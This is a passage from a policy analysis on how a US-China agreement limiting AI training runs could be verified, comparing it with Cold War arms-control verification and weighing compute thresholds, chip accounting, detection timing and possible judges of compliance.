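The act required the secretary of state to send a verification assessment within five days of an agreement with Iran. As under the 1977 rule, the secretary had to assume Iran would use any concealment the deal did not expressly prohibit. Because international inspectors would do most of the checking, the secretary also had to judge whether the International Atomic Energy Agency had the access, money, staff and authority for the job, a question that had not arisen with Moscow.

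The Iran deal differed from a treaty mainly in how many senators had to support it. As a treaty, it would have needed 67 votes. Under the 2015 act, Congress could stop the sanctions relief only by passing a resolution of disapproval, which Obama could veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so 34 senators were enough to save the deal. In the end, 42 senators kept the resolution from coming to a final vote. The same verification could therefore be good enough for an executive agreement but not for a treaty, because the president needed fewer senators to accept it.

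The act also called for the president to certify every 90 days that Iran was carrying out the deal fully and verifiably, and that continued sanctions relief was proportionate and vital to American security. In October 2017 Trump declined to certify this. International inspectors were still reporting that Iran was within the deal's limits, but his administration objected mainly that the sanctions relief was out of proportion to what Iran had given up. He withdrew the United States from the deal the following May.

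## Which standard suits an agreement on AI

The missile treaties and the Iran deal limited things that take years to build. An agreement on AI would limit what a state does with computers it may already own, and no president has yet had to tell the Senate how well the United States could check that. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, quoted Nitze's definition in full and adopted it as a goal.

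For weapons such as military drones, Mittelsteadt proposed that inspectors examine only the parts that control critical functions, such as firing, and check whether an AI program could send those parts instructions. The rest of the machine would stay secret. Because an owner could change the software after the inspectors left, he also proposed ways to check that the code stayed the same. Time is a greater problem for agreements on developing the most capable AI models, because a developer can finish a model in weeks.

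### A reference case

In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, describes an agreement specific enough to test. The United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a compute threshold and let the other side monitor it. During training, computers adjust a model's internal settings, called weights, by working through huge amounts of data. Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters would keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A joint technical body would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong.

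Both countries could keep training models of any size if they declared them. The agreement would give each side warning, so that neither had to mobilise in a hurry after a surprise. Daley thinks this could appeal to both governments only if neither expected a short lead to become a lasting monopoly. A government that expected to win outright would have no reason to warn its rival, whatever the verification system.

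### Which breaches would be significant

Nitze's definition covers only militarily significant violations. Analysts could judge the significance of a hidden missile force by comparing it with the declared one, but the significance of a hidden training run depends on what the resulting model can do, which the number of operations used in training indicates only roughly.

Under Daley's agreement, a secret training run can be roughly compared with the runs countries declare. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and both countries openly train models with 10²⁷. A secret run slightly over the threshold would break the agreement but probably wouldn't produce anything that would surprise the other side, while a run of 10²⁸ might. On this view, a breach becomes significant when the secret run is about as large as the largest declared runs, and that size will change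 as the technology does.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requiring approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards AI much more capable than people as a threat to human survival. They set the limits low because nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous. By their figures, training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model already in public use, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so a run just over the limit would be illegal but not especially dangerous.

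A low limit therefore gives inspectors a margin. If danger began at 10²⁶ operations, a cheat would have to exceed the limit a hundredfold to reach it, which would give the other side more time to notice the violation. But the margin shrinks whenever researchers find ways to get the same ability from fewer operations.

### What would reveal an undeclared run

A government could cheat by assembling a hidden cluster of chips or by using a declared data centre for a run it did not report. A large hidden cluster needs specialised chips, power and cooling. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that computing resources are measurable and that only a few companies have large amounts of them. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) suggests requiring the leading chip producers to hand over production and sales records, then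 comparing the totals with the chips at visible sites. Satellite images and electricity data would help locate any missing chips.

This is much like tracking missiles from the factory gate, and it depends on the opening count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China, in breach of American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total computing power. An honest Chinese declaration would include these chips, but American officials could compare it only with this wide range of estimates. They had a similar problem with the Soviet count of SS-20s.

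Satellites are little help with a declared data centre, because the building looks the same whatever its computers are doing. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a long study from Oxford, conclude that outsiders can't reliably learn the details of another state's computations without its cooperation. They propose a system that would work roughly as follows:

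1. Inspectors from both sides check the hardware in the data centre and then monitor it for tampering.
2. As the computers work, the chips or the network equipment produce "cryptographic commitments". These are short codes that do not reveal the data but would no longer match if anyone changed it.
3. The operator later takes the data to a neutral data centre that both sides have inspected.
4. Software there confirms that the data match the codes, tests whether the run followed the rules, and reports only the result.

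Sandia's engineers proposed similar codes for Votkinsk, but the Oxford system is more ambitious because it also hides the data from the other side. The table gives the study's July 2025 ratings.

| Type of agreement | Verifiable at once? | Verifiable after five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Transferring AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
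| Pooling resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating computations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Daley's agreement would regulate computations in data centres, so by these ratings the two countries could not have verified it in 2025 but might be able to by about 2030. The ratings are the researchers' judgements and rest on four deliberately pessimistic assumptions: that developers can spread training across many sites with little loss, that methods may improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover even that work. If any of these is wrong, verification should be easier. But the "yes" for data centres depends on years of security work, and Harack and colleagues knew of no civilian AI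 data centre that experts thought could withstand a serious attack by a state with strong hacking skills.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), a later paper from the same Oxford institute, develops a way to collect evidence about how known clusters are used. It does not cover undeclared chips, so intelligence agencies would still have to find hidden clusters.

An article in AI Frontiers argues that verification need not wait for new technology. It proposes that the United States and China place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies, with read-only access to messages, code, experiment records and data on chip use. Companies already keep most of these records.

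The two proposals differ mainly in how much secrecy they try to preserve. The Oxford system is for states that refuse to expose their data. The AI Frontiers article accepts that inspectors would learn trade secrets, and argues that a determined government could steal most of them anyway. This may be true of companies, but the argument is weaker for military computers, which a government might well choose for a secret run and would be least willing to open to inspectors.

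### How long there is to respond

Nitze required detection "in time to respond effectively". The length of a training run sets a rough limit on that time:

days = operations ÷ (chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × 86,400)

If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of an H100, and the run uses 40 per cent of that capacity, 100,000 chips complete 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. They reach 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. Daley doesn't name a threshold, so the table gives times for both 10²⁶ and MIRI's limit of 10²⁴.

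| Chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 289 days | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |

Chips five times as fast would cut the 29 days to less than six. A cheat could assemble 100,000 chips from only about 15 per cent of the median number smuggled, though it would also have to connect and power them without anyone noticing.

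Quarterly inspections would be too slow for the larger clusters. A government that knew the schedule could begin a 29-day training run the day after a visit and finish two months before the next one. Even if the run began at a random point in the quarter, it would have only about a one-in-three chance of overlapping with an inspection. About 32,000 chips would be enough to complete 10²⁶ operations between visits. Inspectors might find traces of a run later, but if the developer had already trained and copied the model, the discovery would be what Daley calls "information, not a warning".

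Continuous monitoring could raise an alarm within a day, but governments would then need time to decide how to respond. The United States took about five years to raise the 9M729 missile with Moscow. Even if analysts took only a week to rule out innocent explanations and diplomats argued for another two, a government would have about a week left to act before a 29-day run ended. A run on 10,000 chips would reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations before the analysts had finished.

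Milburn and Watman thought a new weapon took ten years or more to get from research to deployment, over a hundred times as long as the 29-day run. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because a training run comes at the end of a longer effort to buy chips, build a data centre and connect it to power. Analysts watching that effort might get a year or more of warning about a new cluster. But a government that diverts chips from permitted work can skip this preparation.

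The two sides would also differ on timing. Harack and colleagues observe that the side doing the checking wants short delays, while the side under inspection may want longer ones, because data become less sensitive with age. A three-month delay might be a small concession in verifying limits on a missile, but a month-long training run would be over before the other side learned of it.

### Denying the benefit of a finished model

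Nitze argued that hidden missiles would become less reliable every year. A trained model, however, does not decay in storage, and its owner can copy it to other sites at very little cost. Destroying the chips that trained the model would not destroy it.

The formula for the value of cheating therefore needs a change. Let a be the chance of detecting the run before it ends and b the chance of detecting it only afterwards. A response during the run cancels the whole gain, G, but a late response cancels only a share of it, k. With r as the chance of a response and C as the cost of hiding the run, cheating is worth:

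(1 − r(a + kb))G − C

Suppose that the victim always responds, and that an early response cancels all of the cheat's gain but a late one cancels only a fifth. With quarterly checks, the chance of early detection (a) might be 30 per cent and the chance of late detection (b) 60 per cent, which leaves the cheat with an average of 58 per cent of the gain before costs. With continuous monitoring, a might be 90 per cent and b zero, which leaves 10 per cent. The total chance of detection is 90 per cent in both cases, but the cheat keeps almost six times as much when detection usually comes late.

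A government that found the run in progress could demand a halt. If that failed, Scher and colleagues would allow sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, action to disrupt the project. The AI Frontiers article mentions cyberattacks that would spoil the training. Sabotage might deny the violator its model, but it could also start a larger conflict, so a false alarm would be very dangerous.

States could still act after a training run had ended. Models need chips to run as well as to train, so limits on the chip supply could stop a model's owner from using it at scale. Harack and colleagues suggest that states with enough control over chips could allow only verified models to run at scale. This would not prevent uses that need few chips, such as finding a flaw in important software.

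Daley's agreement also permits the injured side to train an equivalent model, and a government that learned of the breach within weeks might catch up before its rival gained much. Under a ban, matching the violator would defeat the purpose, since there would then be two dangerous models instead of one. Nitze's last condition is therefore hard but possible to meet under Daley's agreement, while a government could hardly meet it under MIRI's ban once the training run was over.

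### Would the SALT-era standard be enough?

Officials in the 1970s accepted that they might miss small violations because they expected to catch large ones in time. The blog Continuations applies similar reasoning to AI. It argues that the next step in the AI race, self-improving systems, depends on adding huge amounts of computing capacity, so even a coarse agreement would delay it significantly. It adds that the United States and the Soviet Union did not trust each other either.

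Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) gives this optimism some historical support. He concludes that, with enough preparation, the main difficulties of verifying rules on large-scale training would be no worse than those that governments managed with nuclear weapons. He judges that the strongest nuclear verification systems, including the INF Treaty's, had no known major failures, which is generous given the SS-23s in Eastern Europe. He also notes that international inspectors repeatedly missed undeclared nuclear facilities while their system focused on declared ones. An AI agreement that monitored only declared data centres could miss undeclared ones in the same way.

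The SALT-era standard suits a limit on building new data centres better than a threshold on training runs. Construction is slow and hard to hide, so failing to detect it for a month or two matters little, but a training run can begin and end in that time.

### Small runs and better methods

In 1992 James Baker required the United States to detect significant violations and also patterns of marginal ones. There is a good technical case for a similar requirement in an agreement on AI. MIRI's *Summary* of its earlier research on verification warns that monitoring large data centres encourages cheats to spread their training across many small ones. If a hundred sites with 1,000 chips each lost no efficiency by working together, they would reach 10²⁶ operations in 29 days, while a single site would need eight years.

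Suppose the other side has an independent 5 per cent chance of finding each site. It will almost certainly find at least one, but one small cluster proves very little, and its chance of finding five or more is only about 56 per cent. Analysts who dismissed small clusters as insignificant might never connect them. The agreement would also need a rule for adding up related runs. Without one, a developer could train a model to just below the threshold, save it, and call the next stage a new run.

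Better training methods can make a threshold obsolete without anyone breaking it. If the number of operations needed to reach a given ability halved each year, then after three years a legal, undeclared run of 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations would produce what had once taken 10²⁶. Baker's addition would not help, since there would be no violation to detect. The SS-19 exposed a similar weakness in SALT I's limit on silos.

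Daley accepts that training compute is a temporary proxy for ability, partly because a model can gain new abilities by doing more computation while it answers. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* goes further, arguing that checking only totals, such as the operations used in training, will not be enough. To replace an obsolete threshold, the parties would need a procedure for lowering it, which they would have to negotiate in advance.

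### If the harm is irreversible

Both American standards assume that the injured side will survive a violation and can respond to it. Scher and colleagues think a single AI system far more capable than people could permanently take power away from humanity. If so, a government could not undo the damage by responding later, and even a small chance of failing to detect a training run might be too large.

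If a state tried to evade an AI ban once a year for ten years, and each attempt had Milburn and Watman's 94 per cent chance of detection, there would be a 46 per cent chance that at least one attempt succeeded. That risk might be tolerable if each success added a few missiles, but not if one success could be fatal.

MIRI's proposal deals with this mainly by making the treaty more restrictive. Its coalition would gather existing chips into monitored facilities, track new ones and restrict research that could make the limits easier to evade. The INF Treaty's total ban similarly made cheating easier to prove. But MIRI's proposal would need far more access than Daley's, and its drafters admit that governments do not yet have the political will for it.

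People who accept the danger can still disagree about how strict the standard should be. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a detailed scenario that recommends a slowdown by the United States and China. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the people who worked on the scenario, estimates the chance of a great future at 95 per cent after a well-run ten-year slowdown, 50 per cent after a crude one enforced by limits on computing, and 20 per cent with no slowdown. These are one person's guesses, but if they are right, even a badly designed agreement is much better than none. Warnke's agency made the same kind of comparison in 1978, when it defended SALT II as better than no treaty.

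The same essay estimates a risk of about 20 per cent that a secret project overtakes the agreement, and of about 50 per cent that the agreement breaks down or seriously weakens within ten years. If these estimates are even roughly right, a standard that catches more secret projects could do harm overall by making the agreement more likely to collapse.

Strict verification would also get harder as the world built more chips. A colleague of the essay's author estimates that a competent secret Chinese project could divert about 0.5 per cent of the world's computing power. If the world had 20 million chips of H100 strength, that would be 100,000 chips. To rule out a hidden group of that size, inspectors would have to account for 99.5 per cent of all chips. If the world had 200 million chips, they would have to account for 99.95 per cent to rule out the same 100,000.

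### Is transparency enough?

Some researchers would start with agreements that need much less verification. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that both countries would gain from sharing advances in AI testing and safety, and that China has useful experience in registering and testing models without greatly slowing innovation. An American laboratory could run a Chinese safety test and check whether it worked without knowing what else China was developing.

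Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, doubt that it is time for AI arms control. They point out that nuclear inspectors relied on physical measurements, such as the neutron readings that distinguished an SS-20 from an SS-25, and that nobody has an equivalent way to detect whether an AI system will cause harm. They discuss confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits. Their objection applies strongly to rules on how AI systems behave but less to Daley's threshold, since chips and electricity are physical too.

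The Uppsala scores discussed earlier offer another reason to start with lighter measures. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on six features, including the number of verification mechanisms, the depth of inspectors' access and whether inspections were automatic. Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points more on average than those on low-risk weapons, with many exceptions. The Open Skies Treaty, which let states fly over one another's territory to take photographs, scored 36.47, above the average for the high-risk group. The paper concludes that reporting duties and checks triggered by particular events would transfer to AI more easily than deep access to models and training data.

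Their scores are a rough guide at best. They come from a two-day event in April 2026, and the researchers chose the weights themselves, giving the most weight to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access. The scores describe what a treaty provides for, not whether it worked. The INF Treaty has one of the highest scores, although its inspectors missed the SS-23s. None of the six features measures how soon an inspector would discover a violation, which matters most for a training run.

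Mittelsteadt argues that verification that fails Nitze's test may still discourage cheating and reduce harm if it leaves a would-be cheat unsure of escaping discovery. The danger is that governments will rely on declarations they cannot check. The Bush administration could accept that risk in the Moscow Treaty because it was giving up little. A government that slowed its own AI development because of a rival's unverified promise would have much more to lose. Limits on training are therefore not worth having without strong verification, although shared safety research is.

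### Daley's feedback loop

Daley mainly argues that if a government responds to this uncertainty by asking for the highest standard it can get, agreement can become less likely, because each attempt to solve one verification problem makes another worse.

To confirm that a data centre has not exceeded the threshold, inspectors may want to see how many chips it has, how they are connected and what they are working on. The same information could reveal how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, which sites do secret work and how a leading laboratory organises its research. The host therefore restricts the data, which leaves the inspecting country less certain. Opponents of the agreement there then use that uncertainty to demand a higher standard, which they can do when the standard is a political settlement, as Gallagher describes it. Meeting the higher standard requires more access,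 which makes the host more afraid of spying.

AI speeds this up. Better analysis can find a forbidden run in less data, but it can also extract more secrets from data that seemed harmless. A government deciding what to hand over must consider what its rival might extract from stored records with future systems. So improved monitoring, which should make agreement easier, can make both sides less willing to share anything.

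Disputes over how much inspection is enough can narrow what a treaty covers, as the test ban talks of 1963 show. Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, and the two sides also disagreed about other things. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which most needed inspection.

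Daley proposes to slow the loop by designing monitoring that lets inspectors learn whether a run complied, but little else. The design would also let the host check what they collected. He wants experts to test possible methods of cheating, under assumptions both sides have agreed on, before negotiators commit. A group of scientists spent two decades doing comparable work for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but AI negotiators would need results much sooner. These measures would help with honest doubts but would not satisfy an opponent who wants no agreement.

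Nitze's definition, together with a rule for adding up small runs, best fits Daley's case. Because the agreement lets both sides keep developing AI, each could tolerate a minor breach and answer a large one by speeding up its own work. Near-certainty would require access that neither is likely to grant. A ban meant to prevent irreversible harm would need a stricter standard than Nitze's, because it would have to stop a dangerous run before it finished. It would probably have to meet that standard through low limits and control of chips, because inspectors alone could not guarantee that every warning would come in time.

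Under either agreement, the parties would have to state the standard in numbers. For declared sites, they might require a 90 per cent chance of detecting, within three days, any undeclared run on course to exceed 10²⁷ operations. They might set a separate figure for hidden clusters. In 1992, the Joint Chiefs declined to give the Senate such a figure for hidden missiles under START. Before anyone signed an AI agreement, engineers could test the figure for declared sites by staging secret runs in a monitored data centre and counting how many the inspectors caught.

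## Who would judge the verification of an AI agreement

Once the parties set a figure, someone has to decide whether a monitoring system meets it. Under the missile treaties, each government decided for itself. As of early December 2026, the United States and China had not chosen a judge for AI, because they had agreed on nothing that needed verifying.

### What the two governments have agreed

During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel to communicate about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements side by side. They are nearly identical, except that the White House refers to "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*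 (Lonergan, 2026) points out that the plans include no means of verification or enforcement, and treats them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control.

The channel relies on each side to report its own accidents. If a laboratory lost control of a model and its government did not report it, the other government would have no agreed way to find out. Two days before the leaders met again in November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements had not explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

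The next exchange was due that month. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Xi called for coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Neither account mentions verification or a separate session of officials, so it is unclear whether the planned exchange took place. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as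 trade, tech disputes linger*, expected the leaders to meet again in Miami in December.

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first round took place in September as part of trade talks. Treasury Secretary Bessent has been the main American spokesman on the dialogue, but the laws on verifiability assessments and noncompliance reports give the Treasury no role. If the talks turned to limits on training, the State Department and the intelligence agencies would have to judge terms that the Treasury had shaped.

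Independent checks on American companies could not replace verification between the United States and China. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, considers a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to place independent evaluators inside AI companies. She thinks they could supply part of the technical basis for an agreement, but would not settle matters "between strategic rivals". An evaluator at an American company would have no right to enter a Chinese laboratory, and Beijing would have little reason to trust the evaluator's reports. The evaluators could still be useful later if they made companies keep reliable records of training runs, because treaty inspectors would want the same records.

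### Whether the 1977 law covers AI

The law requires the secretary of state to assess how far the United States can verify "any arms control, nonproliferation, or disarmament agreement" it has concluded. The relevant section of the U.S. Code does not define those terms or make the duty depend on an agreement's title, so a limit on training runs might be covered even if both governments called it a safety pact. The argument against coverage is that the agreement would limit computing, most of it for commercial products, rather than weapons.

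A neighbouring section supports both readings. It entitles the secretary to details of other agencies' proposals, and since 1978 it has referred to "technology with potential military application" as well as weapons systems. Congress evidently thought that arms control officials should look beyond finished weapons. But a secretary who did not want to report could answer that Congress included such technology in that section and left it out of the one on verification. In practice the secretary would probably decide which reading to follow, at least until Congress objected.

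If the law did apply, the secretary would have to assume that China would use any method of concealment the agreement did not expressly prohibit. A Chinese developer might divide a training run among many sites, rent computers in a third country or disguise training as ordinary work for customers. A short agreement that banned none of these methods would get a poor assessment, even if China planned to use none of them.

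The leaders of the two foreign affairs committees can ask for an assessment of a proposal during negotiations, but again only if it concerns arms control, nonproliferation or disarmament. Asking about an AI proposal would at least make the secretary take a position on whether the law applied. Congress would be safer passing a special law, as it did for the Iran deal in 2015. The new law could also require the State Department to keep full negotiating records, as it must for arms control agreements. The argument over the word "its" in the INF Treaty shows why such records matter.

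### Treaty, executive agreement or political commitment

The form of an AI agreement would determine how many senators had to find its verification good enough, as the form of the Iran deal did. A president who doubted that a treaty's verification would satisfy 67 senators could instead ask both houses for simple majorities, or make a political commitment, which would need no vote unless Congress created one. A political commitment would also let the president treat the State Department's assessment as advice.

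That route might not avoid Congress for long. The agreement that Daley describes relies on national law to make companies keep records. The missile treaties mostly concerned weapons that governments owned, but an AI agreement would require private companies to open their buildings and records to foreign inspectors. Some companies would surely challenge a president who ordered this without a statute. Members of Congress could use the debate on such a statute to question whether the inspections were good enough.

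### Who in Washington could make the estimate

Under New START, the intelligence agencies estimated how well the United States could monitor Russia, and the Pentagon judged whether cheating would matter. No single agency has as full a picture of foreign computing. Intelligence agencies can look for secret data centres and smuggled chips. The Commerce Department administers export controls on chips, chip makers know what they have sold, and cloud companies know what a large training run looks like from inside a data centre. Daley lists all of these groups among those that would have to carry out an agreement, and warns that each has its own secrets and incentives.

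The director of national intelligence could combine the agencies' information in a joint estimate, with separate confidence ratings for declared sites and hidden clusters. Confidence about hidden clusters would start low. The low and high ends of Epoch AI's estimate of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 differ by 1.3 million, enough for 13 clusters of 100,000 chips each.

Judging significance would be harder still. Pentagon officials know how extra missiles would affect a war, but they have less experience with a civilian model that writes software and might also find flaws in military networks. Employees of the companies that train such models are best able to predict what a secret training run would produce, but those companies would have a financial interest in the answer, because a finding that China had committed a serious violation might free them from the agreement's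 limits. Wagman thinks it is fair to ask whether companies' calls for a slowdown also serve their competitive interests. Officials should be just as sceptical of a company's opinion about a rival's violation.

The parties could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance, as Daley proposes, on what counts as a significant breach and what its consequences will be. If they set a maximum number of operations for a run, specialists would only have to estimate whether a run had exceeded it. Some proposed limits are not numerical. Wagman proposes that both countries slow down when warning signs appear, such as AI doing much more of the work of AI research, or developers no longer knowing what their systems are doing. These may be better signs of danger than a count of operations, but honest experts could easily disagree about whether they had appeared.

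### Beijing's judgement of the United States

China would apply its own standard to American compliance and need not adopt Nitze's. Wagman asks how China would know that an American laboratory had not continued its work in secret. The United States would face the same problem with China, but the same rules would not give both countries equal assurance.

Epoch AI's figures imply that China had computing power equal to about 2 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. Suppose the United States had 10 million, and inspectors could account for 99 per cent of the chips in each country. That would leave 20,000 chips unaccounted for in China and 100,000 in the United States. At the speed assumed earlier, the missing American chips could complete 10²⁶ operations in 29 days, while the Chinese ones would need about 145. Chinese negotiators could therefore reasonably ask for closer inspection of the United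 States than they accepted at home. Many senators would call that a concession, so it might be easier to set the same maximum number of missing chips for both sides.

The two governments may also disagree about which violations matter. Lonergan observes that Chinese leaders consider AI's risks to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security. For example, they might be alarmed by an American model that was very good at helping people evade censorship, which few American officials would consider a threat.

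A full Chinese declaration would also carry a risk that Soviet missile declarations did not, because it would have to include the smuggled chips, and their serial numbers and locations could help American investigators trace the smugglers. The United States announced further limits on China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Beijing would want assurance that whoever checked its declaration could not pass it to the officials who enforce those limits.

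### Four possible judges

The table rates four arrangements on independence, access to secrets and power to act. The ratings are rough, and the reasons follow.

| Judge | Independence | Access to secrets | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each government, as under SALT and the INF Treaty | Low | Full access to its own intelligence, limited access inside the other country | High |
| Joint technical secretariat | Moderate | Good at declared sites, poor elsewhere | Low |
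| Expert panel | Depends on who appoints it | High for a national panel, lower for a joint one | None |
| International body | Fairly high | Whatever members provide or inspectors find | Low |

#### Each government for itself

Precedent favours leaving the judgement to each government. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examines 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015 and finds that the parties to bilateral treaties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. The bilateral examples it names were all between Washington and Moscow, so the figure may reflect the habits of those two governments more than a general rule.

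Only a government can compare inspectors' reports with its own secret intelligence and decide on a response. But its officials may want a particular answer. Hafemeister thought this happened in 1987 with the charge over Soviet nuclear tests, which Washington did not withdraw until 1990. In a dispute over a month-long training run, the president would have to act within days, too soon for outside scientists to correct a mistake.

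#### A joint secretariat

The joint technical body in Daley's agreement would be a secretariat that both countries governed. He wants it to establish in advance what its tools could reveal beyond whether a country is complying, including what someone could learn by asking repeated questions or combining the answers with other data. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks. Daley accepts that these results do not show the methods would withstand a hostile state.

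If each country appointed half of the secretariat's board, a country suspected of a violation could block a finding against it. The staff might avoid this by publishing measurements without a board vote. For instance, they could report that a site's records accounted for 97 per cent of its computing time, and leave the governments to decide whether that was a violation.

Hidden clusters are a bigger problem. The United States would be very unlikely to give its best intelligence to an office with Chinese staff, so the secretariat would see little evidence about undeclared sites. It would also depend on other countries that host chips and cloud services, as Daley acknowledges.

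#### An expert panel

Daley also suggests a panel of experts, "appropriately cleared or jointly trusted", to test possible methods of cheating. These two qualities conflict. Americans with security clearances could study secret intelligence, but the Chinese government would have no reason to believe them. A panel with Chinese members might persuade both governments, but it would see less of that intelligence.

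Such a panel would be most useful before a treaty vote. During the test ban debates, opponents pointed out that a state could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. The method was real, but opponents often assumed the most favourable conditions for the cheat, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to carry out. For an AI agreement, Daley would have the panel disclose who paid for its tests of such loopholes and publish the results with a range of uncertainty. The panel could show senators whether exploiting a loophole would take two people a weekend or a hundred engineers a year, but senators would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

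#### An international body

Andersson Sundén and colleagues think a multilateral AI treaty would need its own inspectorate, modeled partly on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. The inspectorate would continuously collect data on electricity, chip exports and the use of cloud services, and unusual readings would automatically trigger inspections. Automatic triggering would avoid a weakness of existing treaties, under which states tend not to request an inspection when the suspect has a powerful protector.

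An automatic system would need limits on when an alarm leads to an inspection. If it checked 1,000 data centres every day and raised a false alarm once in every thousand checks, it would produce about 365 false alarms a year. The INF Treaty never allowed either side more than 20 short-notice inspections a year. The first response to an alarm could instead be a request for more data, with inspectors travelling only if the reply failed to explain the reading. Whoever set the alarm's sensitivity would still largely set the standard of verification.

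Staffing the body would be difficult too. The same paper puts international inspectors' pay at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The body would have to revise its methods every year or two as AI changed. It could not punish either country, and a finding of compliance might not bind them. Trump, for example, left the Iran deal while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was within its limits.

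The two governments disagree strongly on this option. China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

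For Daley's bilateral agreement, dividing the task is probably the most workable choice. A joint secretariat could establish the facts at declared sites, where both sides would need to trust the same measurements. Each government would still search for hidden clusters and decide how to respond, since neither is likely to give up those roles.

### Research that both sides trust

Any of these judges would need equipment and software that both countries trusted. Beijing could suspect that a monitoring device built only by American engineers was spying, and Washington could suspect that one built only by Chinese engineers was designed to miss violations. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), twelve Chinese and Western researchers discuss how the two countries could develop verification methods that both would trust.

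They argue that verification could let the two countries make a wider range of safety commitments, but that governments first have to turn their goals into concrete claims that someone can check. A promise to declare every training run above 10²⁷ operations would be such a claim, while Xi's statement that AI should remain under human control is not yet one. The researchers examine three approaches to checking claims, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They accept that some of the methods are much less mature than others, and that governments and industry need to be involved in the work.

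The nuclear test dispute supports their case, because Washington dropped its charge after scientists from both sides had measured explosions at close range. Daley wants AI experts to work in much shorter cycles than the scientists who prepared the methods for the later test ban treaty, perhaps starting with separate national exercises. American and Chinese teams could each stage hidden runs in their own data centres, try the same detection software and compare how many runs it caught, without having to show each other their models.

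Publishing what the software missed would help a cheater, so Daley would keep the most sensitive methods secret and release only the conclusions. Outsiders would find the results harder to check, but the governments could still compare detection rates. Bessent already expected the dialogue to cover methods of testing AI models. The two governments could add tests of monitoring tools to that dialogue without first accepting any limit on training.
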